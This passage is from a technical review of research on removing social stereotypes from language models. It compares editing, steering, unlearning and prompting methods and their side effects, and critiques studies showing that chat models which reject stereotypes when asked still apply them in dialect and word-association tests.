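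Cho and colleagues produced this effect on purpose, so their study does not show how often it happens by accident. But the study makes Trhlik and colleagues' explanation for the weak result of rewriting more plausible, and it is a reason for caution about any cleaning method that uses a language model to write the replacement text. To judge whether such text is safe to train on, a developer would need to know which model wrote it and how biased that model was.

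## Correcting one stereotype in a finished language model

Most people who use a language model receive it finished and cannot change its pretraining text. They can only edit its parameters, alter its internal activity while it runs, or change the prompt. Chand and colleagues tested all three kinds of correction for side effects, using four techniques on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They aimed each technique at gender, race, religion or profession bias, one at a time, and scored each of the 160 interventions on all four, for 640 evaluations. They conclude there is "no free lunch", because weakening one stereotype often strengthens another or makes the model worse at language. Several other groups report corrections with little or no such harm.

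### The four techniques

Two of the techniques apply Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection inside a language model. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word. To find a gender direction, Chand and colleagues fed in pairs of phrases such as "He is" and "She is", averaged the final layer's hidden states over each phrase, and subtracted one average from the other. They ran principal component analysis on these differences and took the first component, v. While the model read a test sentence, they subtracted each hidden state's entire component along v. *Logit steering* does this at the second-to-last layer only. What Chand and colleagues call *activation patching* does it at each of the last five layers. (Yahia and colleagues used the same name for a different procedure, which restores activity instead of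 removing it.)

Two details may have made these projections weaker than necessary. First, the direction comes from the final layer, but the subtraction also happens at earlier layers, where the gender direction may be somewhat different. Second, principal component analysis finds the direction in which the differences vary, which need not be the direction they share. Suppose "he" minus "she" is (1, 0.2) for one pair of phrases and (1, −0.2) for another. The shared gender difference is in the first number. Standard principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average, (1, 0), which leaves variation only in the second number, so the projection would remove the wrong direction. Chand and colleagues do not say whether their code subtracts the average, so it is unclear whether this happened.

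BiasEdit, the third technique, changes the model's weights, meaning the parameters that connect one layer to the next. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, designed it to work as follows:

1. Compare the probabilities that the model gives to the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a batch of sentences, and compute how each of the chosen weights would have to move to narrow the gap.
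2. Feed the result to a small *editor network*, which outputs a change to those weights.
3. Apply the change, score the edited model, and train the editor network to produce changes that score better.

The score to be minimised has two parts:

debiasing loss = KL(stereotyped ‖ anti-stereotyped) + KL(anti-stereotyped ‖ stereotyped)

retention loss = KL(unrelated, before the edit ‖ unrelated, after the edit)

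Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. The debiasing loss pushes the model to treat "girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the version with "determined" alike. The retention loss keeps the model's predictions for the meaningless version with "fish" the same. Neither loss prevents changes to stereotypes about groups that the training sentences leave out.

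The fourth technique puts a prompt before the test sentence. For gender, the prompt contains an instruction to treat all genders equally and examples of neutral statements. The score uses only the probabilities of the test sentence. Seven of the ten models are pretrained models with no training in following instructions, so this is a hard test of prompting.

### What happened in the 160 interventions

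Chand and colleagues used the StereoSet items in which a full sentence follows a context. For example, the stereotyped continuation of "My neighbor is Hispanic" is that he doesn't speak English.

Chand and colleagues judged success mainly by ICAT, the score that combines fluency with neutrality. ICAT improved significantly on the targeted type of bias in 20.6% of interventions (33 of 160). On untargeted types, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of evaluations (about 151 of 480). They do not report how often untargeted scores improved significantly, so it is unclear from these percentages whether harmful side effects outnumbered helpful ones.

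On average, correcting profession bias lowered the ICAT score for profession by 3.16 points. Correcting race bias lowered the score for race by 1.70 points and the score for profession by 3.20. The two larger drops are barely statistically significant (t = −2.22 and −2.28, with 40 runs each), and about one of the 16 combinations of target and test would reach that level by chance. The t-values imply a standard deviation of about 9 points across runs, so a few badly damaged models could account for much of the average loss.

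A simpler question is how often each technique lowered the stereotype score (SS) it was aimed at:

| Technique | Runs in which the target SS fell |
|---|---|
| Projection at one layer | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Projection at the last five layers | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |
| Prompt | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| BiasEdit | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

The total is 78 of 160, slightly under half. A technique that only changed the model's closest decisions at random would lower SS about half the time. BiasEdit clearly did better, but the other three did not. Three quarters of the study therefore measures the side effects of corrections that mostly failed. The results are a useful warning about these versions of the techniques, but weak evidence about the side effects of successfully removing a stereotype.

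Even BiasEdit's figure may be too favourable, because Chand and colleagues appear to have trained its editor networks on the same StereoSet items they used for testing. They also counted any drop in SS as a success, so a fall from 52 to 40 would count even though it leaves the model further from the neutral score of 50. A rise from 44 to 50 would count as a failure.

### How much of the harm is stereotyping

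ICAT can fall even when a model becomes less stereotyped. A model with a language modelling score (LMS) of 95 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 76. If a correction lowers SS to 58 but also lowers LMS to 88, ICAT drops to 73.9. LMS fell in seven of the ten models, and the smaller models generally lost the most, so some of the 31.5% probably reflects lost fluency, which users would notice, rather than one prejudice replacing another. Lost fluency doesn't explain everything, because Chand and colleagues also plot the changes in SS alone, and many interventions that lowered the target's SS raised it elsewhere.

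Chance affects the religion score most, because the test has only 78 items on religion, compared with 242 on gender, 827 on profession and 976 on race. The standard error of the religion score is about 6 points. A before-and-after comparison removes some of this error by using the same items both times, but answers can still flip at random. If 16 of the 78 religion answers flip, each as likely to go one way as the other, the score typically moves by 4 items, or about 5 points. If the same share of the race answers flips, the score typically moves by about 1.4 points.

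The largest side effects, good and bad, were on religion, followed by gender. These are also the two smallest sets of items, which could explain the large effects. Chand and colleagues mention this possibility, but later treat religion as a prime example of how biases are entangled inside a model. With so few items, the size of the religion effects is weak evidence of entanglement.

They also conclude that debiasing significantly worsened the models' overall usefulness in the majority of runs. None of their percentages directly supports this, though it could be true if it means that most runs had at least one bad side effect. Each run has three untargeted evaluations. If the 151 that got significantly worse were spread at random, about 68% of runs would have at least one. If they were concentrated in as few runs as possible, only 51 of the 160 would. It is safer to say that just under a third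 of the untargeted scores got significantly worse.

### Do biases share directions?

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between concepts. In their view, the training text discusses gender, race and religion together, so a model does not learn them separately. The directions that represent these concepts would then not be at right angles, so removing one would also change the others. In an example of such overlap from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), pushing a model towards positive sentiment also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests.

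Chand and colleagues had computed a direction for each of the four bias types in every model, so they could easily have tested this explanation by checking whether side effects were larger where two directions were closer together. They report no such comparison.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) provides better evidence for side effects, using a different method and a different test. The test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics. One question describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which teacher is bad. The ambiguous version doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "not answerable". The other version adds facts that determine the answer.

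One study corrected only gender bias, in chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, with the original model as the reference for both. The researchers made 7,694 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from 3,847 gender questions. After training, accuracy rose on most characteristics when they pooled the ambiguous and unambiguous versions of the test questions. On the ambiguous questions alone, accuracy fell significantly for physical appearance in all three models (p < 0.001), and it also fell markedly for sexual orientation and disability.

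The set on physical appearance has 788 ambiguous questions, ten times the number of religion items that Chand and colleagues had, so the lower accuracy is much less likely to be due to chance. But it means only that the models named a person more often when they should have declined, and that person may or may not have been the stereotyped one. The training could have encouraged this, because half of the gender questions contained the answer, and the preferred response to those was a person rather than "not answerable". A model might learn from them to name a person more readily on any topic.

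### Asking the model to avoid bias

A different score on the same test separates stereotyped guesses from other guesses. For ambiguous questions,

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1)

where s is the share of wrong answers that follow the stereotype. The score is 0 if the model never guesses or if its guesses are evenly split, and 1 if it always picks the stereotyped person.

Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, used this score to test two prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 15,556 ambiguous questions. One prompt asks the model to explain which answers rest on invalid assumptions before it answers. The other lets it answer, then tells it to remove bias and answer again. The last column here follows from the other two:

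| Prompt | Accuracy | Bias score | Wrong answers that follow the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 69.8% | 0.136 | 73% |
| Explain first | 83.8% | 0.045 | 64% |
| Answer again | 82.1% | 0.023 | 56% |

Both prompts made the model guess less often, and the remaining guesses were more evenly split. Explaining first moved the score towards 0 for all nine characteristics. Answering again significantly reduced the score for all except religion, but it also changed 4.5% of the answers from right to wrong.

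This looks much better than the prompt results of Chand and colleagues, but the two set-ups are very different. GPT-3.5 Turbo is trained to follow instructions, and the multiple-choice format offers it a neutral answer, which StereoSet does not. The prompts that Gallegos and colleagues used mention no particular group, so their results cannot show whether correcting one stereotype makes another worse. A prompt also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the correction lasts only while the prompt is present.

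### BiasEdit with its developers' settings

Xu and colleagues obtained much larger reductions from BiasEdit than Chand and colleagues did. These are their SS values before and after editing, with the change in LMS for the same items in brackets:

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 (−8.8) | 61.6 → 56.3 (−5.1) | 62.6 → 53.6 (−1.9) |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 (−4.8) | 64.2 → 55.9 (−4.4) | 62.4 → 47.4 (−5.4) |
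| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 (−8.8) | 65.0 → 51.5 (−8.6) | 56.1 → 50.4 (0.0) |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 (−13.4) | 65.0 → 53.5 (−11.8) | 60.9 → 51.1 (−10.0) |

The two studies used different settings. Xu and colleagues trained the editor networks on gender, race and religion together, and used items in which only one word of a sentence changes. They tried several combinations of layers and reported the best one for each model. Chand and colleagues edited the second-to-last layer of every model, corrected one type of bias at a time, and used items with whole sentences. Their results are probably closer to what a developer would get without tuning.

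A 13-point loss in language ability is not small on a scale where random guessing scores 50, although Xu and colleagues describe the effect as little to none. The retention loss prevents a much larger drop. Without it, GPT-2 medium's LMS on the gender items fell by 52 points, to about 41, while its SS was a nearly perfect 52.6.

It is also unclear how far the correction extends beyond the exact words in the test. When Xu and colleagues replaced the trait words with synonyms, editing moved Mistral's gender score further from neutral, from 48.2 to 58.2. The edited Llama 3 scored well on the synonyms, but its three scores are within 0.01 points of those in the main test, which looks like a copying error.

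### Unlearning with a brake

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, went further in protecting the rest of the model. Their method, BiasUnlearn, trains a small set of added weights to minimise

0.4 × forgetting loss + 0.4 × retention loss + 0.2 × KL loss

The retention loss is ordinary training on anti-stereotyped sentences, and the KL loss keeps predictions for unrelated sentences close to the original model's. The forgetting loss makes stereotyped sentences less probable. If r is a sentence's new probability divided by its original one, the loss is

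−(2/β) log sigmoid(−β log r)

and the strength of its push on log r is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, the push is 1 at the start (r = 1) and only 0.18 once the sentence is a tenth as probable as before. The method therefore mostly stops pushing when a sentence has become unlikely, which makes it less destructive than simply training the model to get stereotyped sentences wrong.

To keep the bias from reversing, Liu and colleagues also mix some anti-stereotyped sentences into the set to be forgotten. They also monitor SS on held-out items during training, and if it drops below 50 for one type of bias, they swap that type's stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

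On sentence pairs, the overall stereotype score (SS) fell from 62.7–67.7 to 49.9–51.7 across GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The language modeling score (LMS) fell by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. The correction also affected text continuation. With the chat version of Llama 3, GPT-4 judged 50% of the continuations about gender biased before the correction and 25% after it.

So a correction can bring StereoSet scores close to 50 without much loss of fluency, at least in models of this size. But BiasUnlearn does not contradict the main claim of Chand and colleagues, because it corrected gender, profession, race and religion at the same time, which left no untargeted type in StereoSet that could get worse. Liu and colleagues note that adjusting one type also adjusts related ones. They used different saved copies of each model for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so their scores do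 not show that any single corrected model is near neutral on both tests.

Their most interesting result is that a correction trained on a pretrained model also works when the resulting weight changes are added to the chat version of the same model. Overall SS fell from 66.0 to 50.8 for Llama 3 and from 65.2 to 53.6 for Mistral, and LMS fell by at most 1.2 points. This fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training leaves the internal representation of stereotypes largely intact.

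Liu and colleagues infer that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will also be essentially unbiased. Their experiment does not show this, because they added the correction after fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights by F and the correction changes them by C, they tested base + F + C. Someone who fine-tunes a corrected model gets base + C + F′, where F′ is the change fine-tuning makes from the corrected weights, and F′ may partly cancel C. The earlier experiments on retraining and rebound give some reason to expect that. The transfer does provide a convenient way to apply the correction last, or to apply it again.

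### Switching off heads and neurons

Other researchers try to find the parts of a model that carry a stereotype. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) make the search easier by planting the stereotype first. They add an invented word to a chat model's vocabulary and train only that word's vectors, using 500 short paragraphs about people from a made-up country who are, for example, always late. Each layer's attention mechanism has several heads that work in parallel, and the researchers look for the ones that push the model towards the stereotyped answer when a question contains the invented word. One version of BiasGym switches those heads off. Another leaves them on and adds a steering vector to one layer's activity. This vector is the average activity on unbiased paragraphs minus the average on biased ones.

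A larger model rated how strongly the answers about real countries expressed the stereotypes, from 0 to 3. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 1.49 to 0.73 with the heads off and to 0.57 with steering. Much of this drop came from a debiasing prompt included in both versions, which alone lowered the average to 0.83. In a separate test on the original model, switching off 12 of the identified heads lowered the score only to 1.14, and switching off random heads lowered it to 1.22. The difference between identified and random heads was larger in the other four models, but random heads still produced 30% to 44% of the reduction. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disrupting the model, regardless of which heads are switched off.

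Islam and colleagues also tested 45 national stereotypes that they had not planted. Steering vectors made for the planted ones lowered their average rating on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.45 to 0.03. This welcome side effect probably occurs because the vector points from biased to unbiased writing in general, whichever stereotype the example paragraphs contain. Steering did not change scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while switching off heads lowered them by up to 5 percentage points.

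With training on StereoSet, both versions also brought Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to within about 3 points of neutral on gender, race and religion. Islam and colleagues report no language modeling score (LMS) for those models, so it is unclear how fluent they remained.

In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, the smallest units in a network, that contribute to stereotyped answers in versions of BERT. They turned 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs into fill-in sentences, such as one about who lacks a work ethic. On average, only one to three neurons contributed consistently to the stereotyped answer for each stereotype. They then set the output of the neurons for one bias category, usually 13 to 18 neurons, to zero and measured *perplexity*, which rises as the model gives the expected word less probability.

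The perplexity ratio on the targeted stereotypes was 2.34 for uncased BERT-base and 1.93 for cased BERT-base, compared with 2.03 and 1.30 on control sentences. Voria and colleagues take the lower control figures as evidence that the neurons are specific to the targeted stereotypes. But the control sentences were stereotypes from the other categories, and the uncased model's ratio rose nearly as much on them as on the targets. Higher perplexity also shows only that the model is less sure of the stereotyped group. It could have become less sure of every group without changing how it ranks them.

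### Untargeted stereotypes that moved towards neutral

The most direct counterevidence to Chand and colleagues comes from Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, because they corrected two types of bias and scored seven others. Their method, HEIMAT, needs no prepared list of stereotypes. It starts with sentences such as one about a long-haul truck driver whose gender is left blank, and collects the words the model considers likeliest. It then asks the model for related and opposite words, and builds sets of sentences that differ only in the group they name. Fine-tuning makes the model's predictions for all the sentences in a set more alike by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

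loss = average over i of KL(pᵢ ‖ average of all p)

Suppose a model must choose between "nurse" and "doctor", and gives "nurse" a probability of 0.8 for a woman and 0.2 for a man. The average is 0.5, and the loss is 0.28 bits. The loss falls to 0 whenever the two probabilities are equal, even if they are not 0.5, so the method does not require the model to give the two jobs equal probability.

On CrowS-Pairs, correcting gender and race brought BERT from 58.0 to 50.0 on gender and from 58.1 to 47.5 on race. The untargeted scores in the three English models changed as follows:

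| Untargeted type | BERT | ALBERT | TinyBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 59.9 → 54.1 | 60.5 → 63.4 | 68.0 → 41.3 |
| Nationality | 62.9 → 64.2 | 51.6 → 47.2 | 54.7 → 46.5 |
| Religion | 71.4 → 43.8 | 59.1 → 50.5 | 31.4 → 33.3 |
| Age | 55.2 → 63.2 | 66.5 → 55.2 | 58.6 → 46.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 → 45.2 | 75.0 → 71.4 | 47.6 → 65.5 |
| Physical appearance | 63.5 → 58.7 | 46.0 → 58.7 | 47.6 → 49.2 |
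| Disability | 61.7 → 58.3 | 86.7 → 75.0 | 56.7 → 48.3 |

Fifteen of these 21 scores ended closer to 50, as did 11 of 14 in two French models. Individual changes are uncertain because most categories have about 100 pairs or fewer. BERT's "before" scores also match, to one decimal place, those Nangia and colleagues published in 2020, so the "before" and "after" scores may come from different scoring code. Still, 26 improvements out of 35 would be surprising if the correction had no systematic effect on other types.

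Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that different biases are correlated inside a model, so reducing the prominent ones helps reduce the rest. But across the five models, all seven scores that began below 50 rose, which suggests a slightly different explanation. If the correction had weakened stereotypes in general, these scores should have fallen further. Instead, the models' preferences seem to have weakened in both directions. This could be the intended effect of HEIMAT, which trains a model to predict the same thing whichever group a sentence names. It could also mean that the models' choices became more random.

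An LMS for the corrected models would help decide between these explanations, but Lan and colleagues report general language tests instead. BERT's average score hardly changed, from 79.2 before the correction to 79.1 after. However, they fine-tuned BERT on each task before scoring it, which could have repaired damage that would show up in its raw probabilities.

### Why the studies disagree

Tuning explains more of the disagreement than the choice of models, because several studies used Mistral 7B or a Llama model of similar size. When Liu and colleagues ran BiasEdit on Llama 3 8B with its developers' code and settings, LMS fell by 26 points, about twice the loss that Xu and colleagues had reported. Since one method can give such different results on the same model and benchmark, some of the difference between methods is probably also due to set-up. BiasUnlearn checks its progress during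 training, adjusts each type of bias separately, and stops near 50, whereas Chand and colleagues intervened on the same layers at the same strength in every model.

The studies also measure different things. BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn show how well a method can correct several known biases together. Chand and colleagues and Paraschou and colleagues describe side effects on biases that nobody was correcting. Of the more optimistic studies, only HEIMAT and, more narrowly, BiasGym measured those effects. Their scores for untargeted biases mostly improved, and some changed by 20 points or more. For the question that the Moral Choice Machine papers raised, even an unplanned improvement counts as a failure, because the correction did not leave the rest of the model as it was.

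The loss functions in BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn hold the model's predictions steady only for sentences unrelated to the stereotype, such as the one about girls and fish. A developer who wanted to preserve particular associations could add sentences about them to that part of the loss, to keep each association at its present value instead of moving it to 50. This would protect only the associations the developer added, and the others would still need testing.

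## Chat models that reject stereotypes when asked but still apply them

A chat model will usually say no if asked whether women make bad managers. Post-training may have removed this association or only changed how the model answers questions about it. Gonen and Goldberg's test of word embeddings raised a similar doubt, since "nurse" stayed close to other stereotypically female words after losing its direct link to "she". To test chat models for this, researchers look for prompts that don't ask about a stereotype but whose answers it could still affect.

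### The same message in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a technique from linguistics called the matched guise, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says ... tends to be", and recorded the probability of various next words.

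For an adjective x, the basic measure is a log ratio averaged over the pairs:

association = average of log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took the adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the words that best described various ethnic groups. They also asked the models about African Americans directly. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five strongest associations for each model, including these:

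| Model | Asked about African Americans | Given text in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

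The adjectives in the last column are more negative than those that Americans chose in 1933.

Dialect also affected decisions. The models were less likely to match speakers of African American English with jobs such as professor and economist, and more likely to match them with jobs such as cook and guard. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Dialect alone can therefore change a model's verdict, but these experiments did not test how much it would matter alongside real evidence.

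Hofmann and colleagues found that single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to evoke the stereotypes. They also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a negative reaction to any departure from standard English could not adequately explain the results.

### What human feedback changed

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 went through training with human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. To see what this training does to the stereotypes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, its predecessor without such training. Favourability here runs from −2 to 2:

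| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of stated stereotypes | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Favourability of stated stereotypes | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Strength of dialect stereotypes | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability of dialect stereotypes | −1.146 | −1.029 |

(The journal version prints the first favourability score without its minus sign, but the preprint has it, and the reported t-value fits only the negative number.)

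The stated stereotypes improved significantly, but neither change in the dialect stereotypes was significant. Each average comes from nine prompts, so the test could have missed a small improvement in the dialect stereotypes, though not one as large as the improvement in the stated stereotypes. GPT-3.5 is also a later model and may differ from the earlier one in more than feedback.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that feedback training leaves this prejudice in place because the common datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If so, post-training corrected the association only in the kinds of prompt its examples covered.

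### A word association test for chat models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, started from a model that passes the usual tests. On the ambiguous questions in the BBQ test, GPT-4 correctly declined to pick a person 98% of the time. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which WEAT had earlier adapted for embeddings, into a prompt that works on any chat model. It gives the model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and tells it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

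bias = share of home words given to Julia + share of work words given to Ben − 1

which is 1 if every answer fits the stereotype and 0 if the names are unrelated to the type of word. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each name receives instead, but the paper's worked example uses the version above.)

In one list about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five of the seven humanities to "girl" and five of the seven sciences to "boy", for a bias score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", for a score of 1. Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight chat models, and the larger models tended to be more biased. The words "black" and "white" produced much stronger effects than African or Arab names did.

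A high score can come from a weak association, because the model has to choose a name for every word. If it gives the stereotyped name a probability of 55% each time, the expected score is 0.55 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.10 when the program samples from these probabilities, but 1 when it always takes the more likely name. StereoSet's stereotype score has the same weakness. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with those of the human test.

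Studies of other groups have found a similar gap. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) adapted the test to compare writers of German dialects with writers of standard German.

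### Alignment that strengthened an association

Neither Hofmann and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues compared a pretrained model with its own post-trained version. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did so for Llama 3 70B in *Aligned but Blind*, using 9,232 prompts testing whether the model associates "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons. Direct prompts asked how far the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet", while indirect prompts asked it to pair the words itself.

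On the direct prompts, post-training reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the indirect ones, where 50% is neutral, it raised them from 64.1% to 91.4%. Part of this rise may be because the pretrained model was worse at following instructions, since random answers would pull its score towards 50%. But the association clearly survived post-training, since 91.4% is far above neutral.

Sun and colleagues think that the post-trained model represents "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so that its safety training has no effect. Two variations of the indirect prompts support this. The score stayed about the same, at 93.6%, when the prompt stated that the words were colours. It fell to 38.5% when the researchers replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, meaning the model leaned slightly against the stereotype.

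They then looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B with a variant of the activation patching that Yahia and colleagues used. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model whether a masked word refers to race or colour, and record the probability of each answer.
2. Replace the model's internal activity at the masked word with its activity at "black" or "white" from one of the association prompts.
3. See which answer becomes more probable. The "race-blind score" is the rise for "color" minus the rise for "race", averaged over layers.

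| Source of the activity | Pretrained model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", indirect prompt | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", direct prompt | −0.051 | 0.005 |
| Names, indirect prompt | −0.038 | −0.345 |
| Words marked as colours, indirect prompt | −0.022 | 0.189 |

In the pretrained model, the activity for "black" in an ambiguous prompt is associated about equally with race and colour. After post-training, it is almost the same as the activity for a colour word, while the activity for names is strongly associated with race.

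This is good evidence that post-training changed how the model represents the two words. It is still a hypothesis that representing race activates the safety training. The 8B model is also poorly suited to testing this because, unlike the 70B model, it did not reject stereotypes when asked. It gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct prompts.

The 91.4% may not measure racial bias alone, because the model could be treating "black" as a colour when it pairs the word with "revolver". Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, which is reasonable for judging what users see. But the result with names suggests that post-training strengthened associations with the word "black" more than prejudice against Black people. Dialect does not have this ambiguity, so Hofmann and colleagues' results are better evidence that a racial stereotype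 can survive post-training.

### Strengthening the representation of race

Methods such as projection and LEACE try to remove information about a group, but Sun and colleagues added it. They recorded the model's activity for the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted it at those words in the indirect prompts. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting it in early layers helped most, and after layer 18 of 32 it had little or no effect.

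Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers wrote 431 examples in which a question uses "black" and "white" ambiguously and the answer treats them as racial terms. They trained a small set of added weights in either the early or the late layers:

| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | Indirect prompts (neutral: 50%) | Direct prompts | BBQ | Failed to give an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
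| Early layers | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late layers | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Sun and colleagues describe the early layers as the more effective place to intervene. But on the indirect prompts, both versions end up about equally far from 50%, on opposite sides. The evidence for the early layers comes from the other columns, especially the last, because a model that stops answering questions is less useful.

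The three bias scores improved together, which is an encouraging sign that a correction might hold across tests. But all three concern Black and white people, and the researchers did not report scores for gender or religion. A model trained to interpret ambiguous words racially might also bring up race where it is irrelevant. The researchers acknowledge there may be side effects they did not test for.

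### Ratings side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed their models one text at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets but also showed the models both versions together, as someone might when ranking job applicants. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.

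Kondapally and colleagues measured bias as an effect size d, the average gap between the scores of a tweet's two versions divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. When the models rated tweets separately, the standard English versions scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. Articulation had one of the largest effects, between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, and determination had the smallest. The models may have been partly judging style, because the prompt asked about the tweet's content and not its author.

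The gaps mostly widened when the models rated tweets side by side rather than separately. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by 52% on average. Other versions of Llama were biased in the same direction but did not consistently show this increase. Labeling each tweet's dialect also tended to increase the bias in side-by-side ratings, although it slightly reduced the bias in separate ratings for Llama and DeepSeek. This differs from Hofmann and colleagues' finding that stated attitudes were positive, but they had asked about African Americans as a group, whereas models given a dialect label still saw the original tweet.

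Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. In separate ratings, the effect size fell for about half of the traits. The paper gives conflicting lists of which ones. In its detailed results, laziness and incoherence improved while intelligence and articulation got worse, but its introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the improvements. In side-by-side ratings, which the fine-tuning did not use, the effect size fell for four traits and rose for eight.

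Some of these increases may come from how d is calculated, which is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. Suppose the average gap is 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 0.5, so d is 0.4. If fine-tuning makes most pairs equal, the average gap might fall to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.2. d would then rise to 0.5 even though the gap had halved. The average gaps before and after fine-tuning would help show whether this happened. Even so, the correction clearly did not carry over reliably from one way of asking to the other.

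### Do word associations predict decisions?

One objection to word association tests is that hardly anyone asks a chat model to sort words between the names Julia and Ben. The results matter mainly if they help predict the model's decisions.

Bai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions by having it complete a word list and then make a related decision. For example, it wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score. If the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1.

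This probably overstates how well the test predicts decisions in general. Both tasks were in the same prompt, so GPT-4's word list was in its context when it made the decisions. The decisions closely mirrored the lists, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. As with the dialect ratings, GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it considered one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study science, it said yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities.

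Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, applied both tests to medicine with ten models. Their abstract states that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the odds ratios they report are below 1, which means that higher association scores went with fewer discriminatory decisions. For gender, the ratio was 0.055, so the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 18 times lower for each one-point rise in the score. Jia and colleagues suggest that strong cues trigger safety training. A reversed label in the analysis would also produce such ratios, so they are weak evidence either way.

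On scales where 0 is neutral, religion had a low average association score (0.18) but the highest average decision score (0.40), while socioeconomic status had a high association score (0.56) but the lowest decision score (0.12). On health insurance, GPT-4o's association score was 1, the maximum, yet its decisions leaned slightly the other way (−0.16). A developer who used the word test to decide which biases to fix first would have put socioeconomic status ahead of religion, even though the decisions about religion were more biased.

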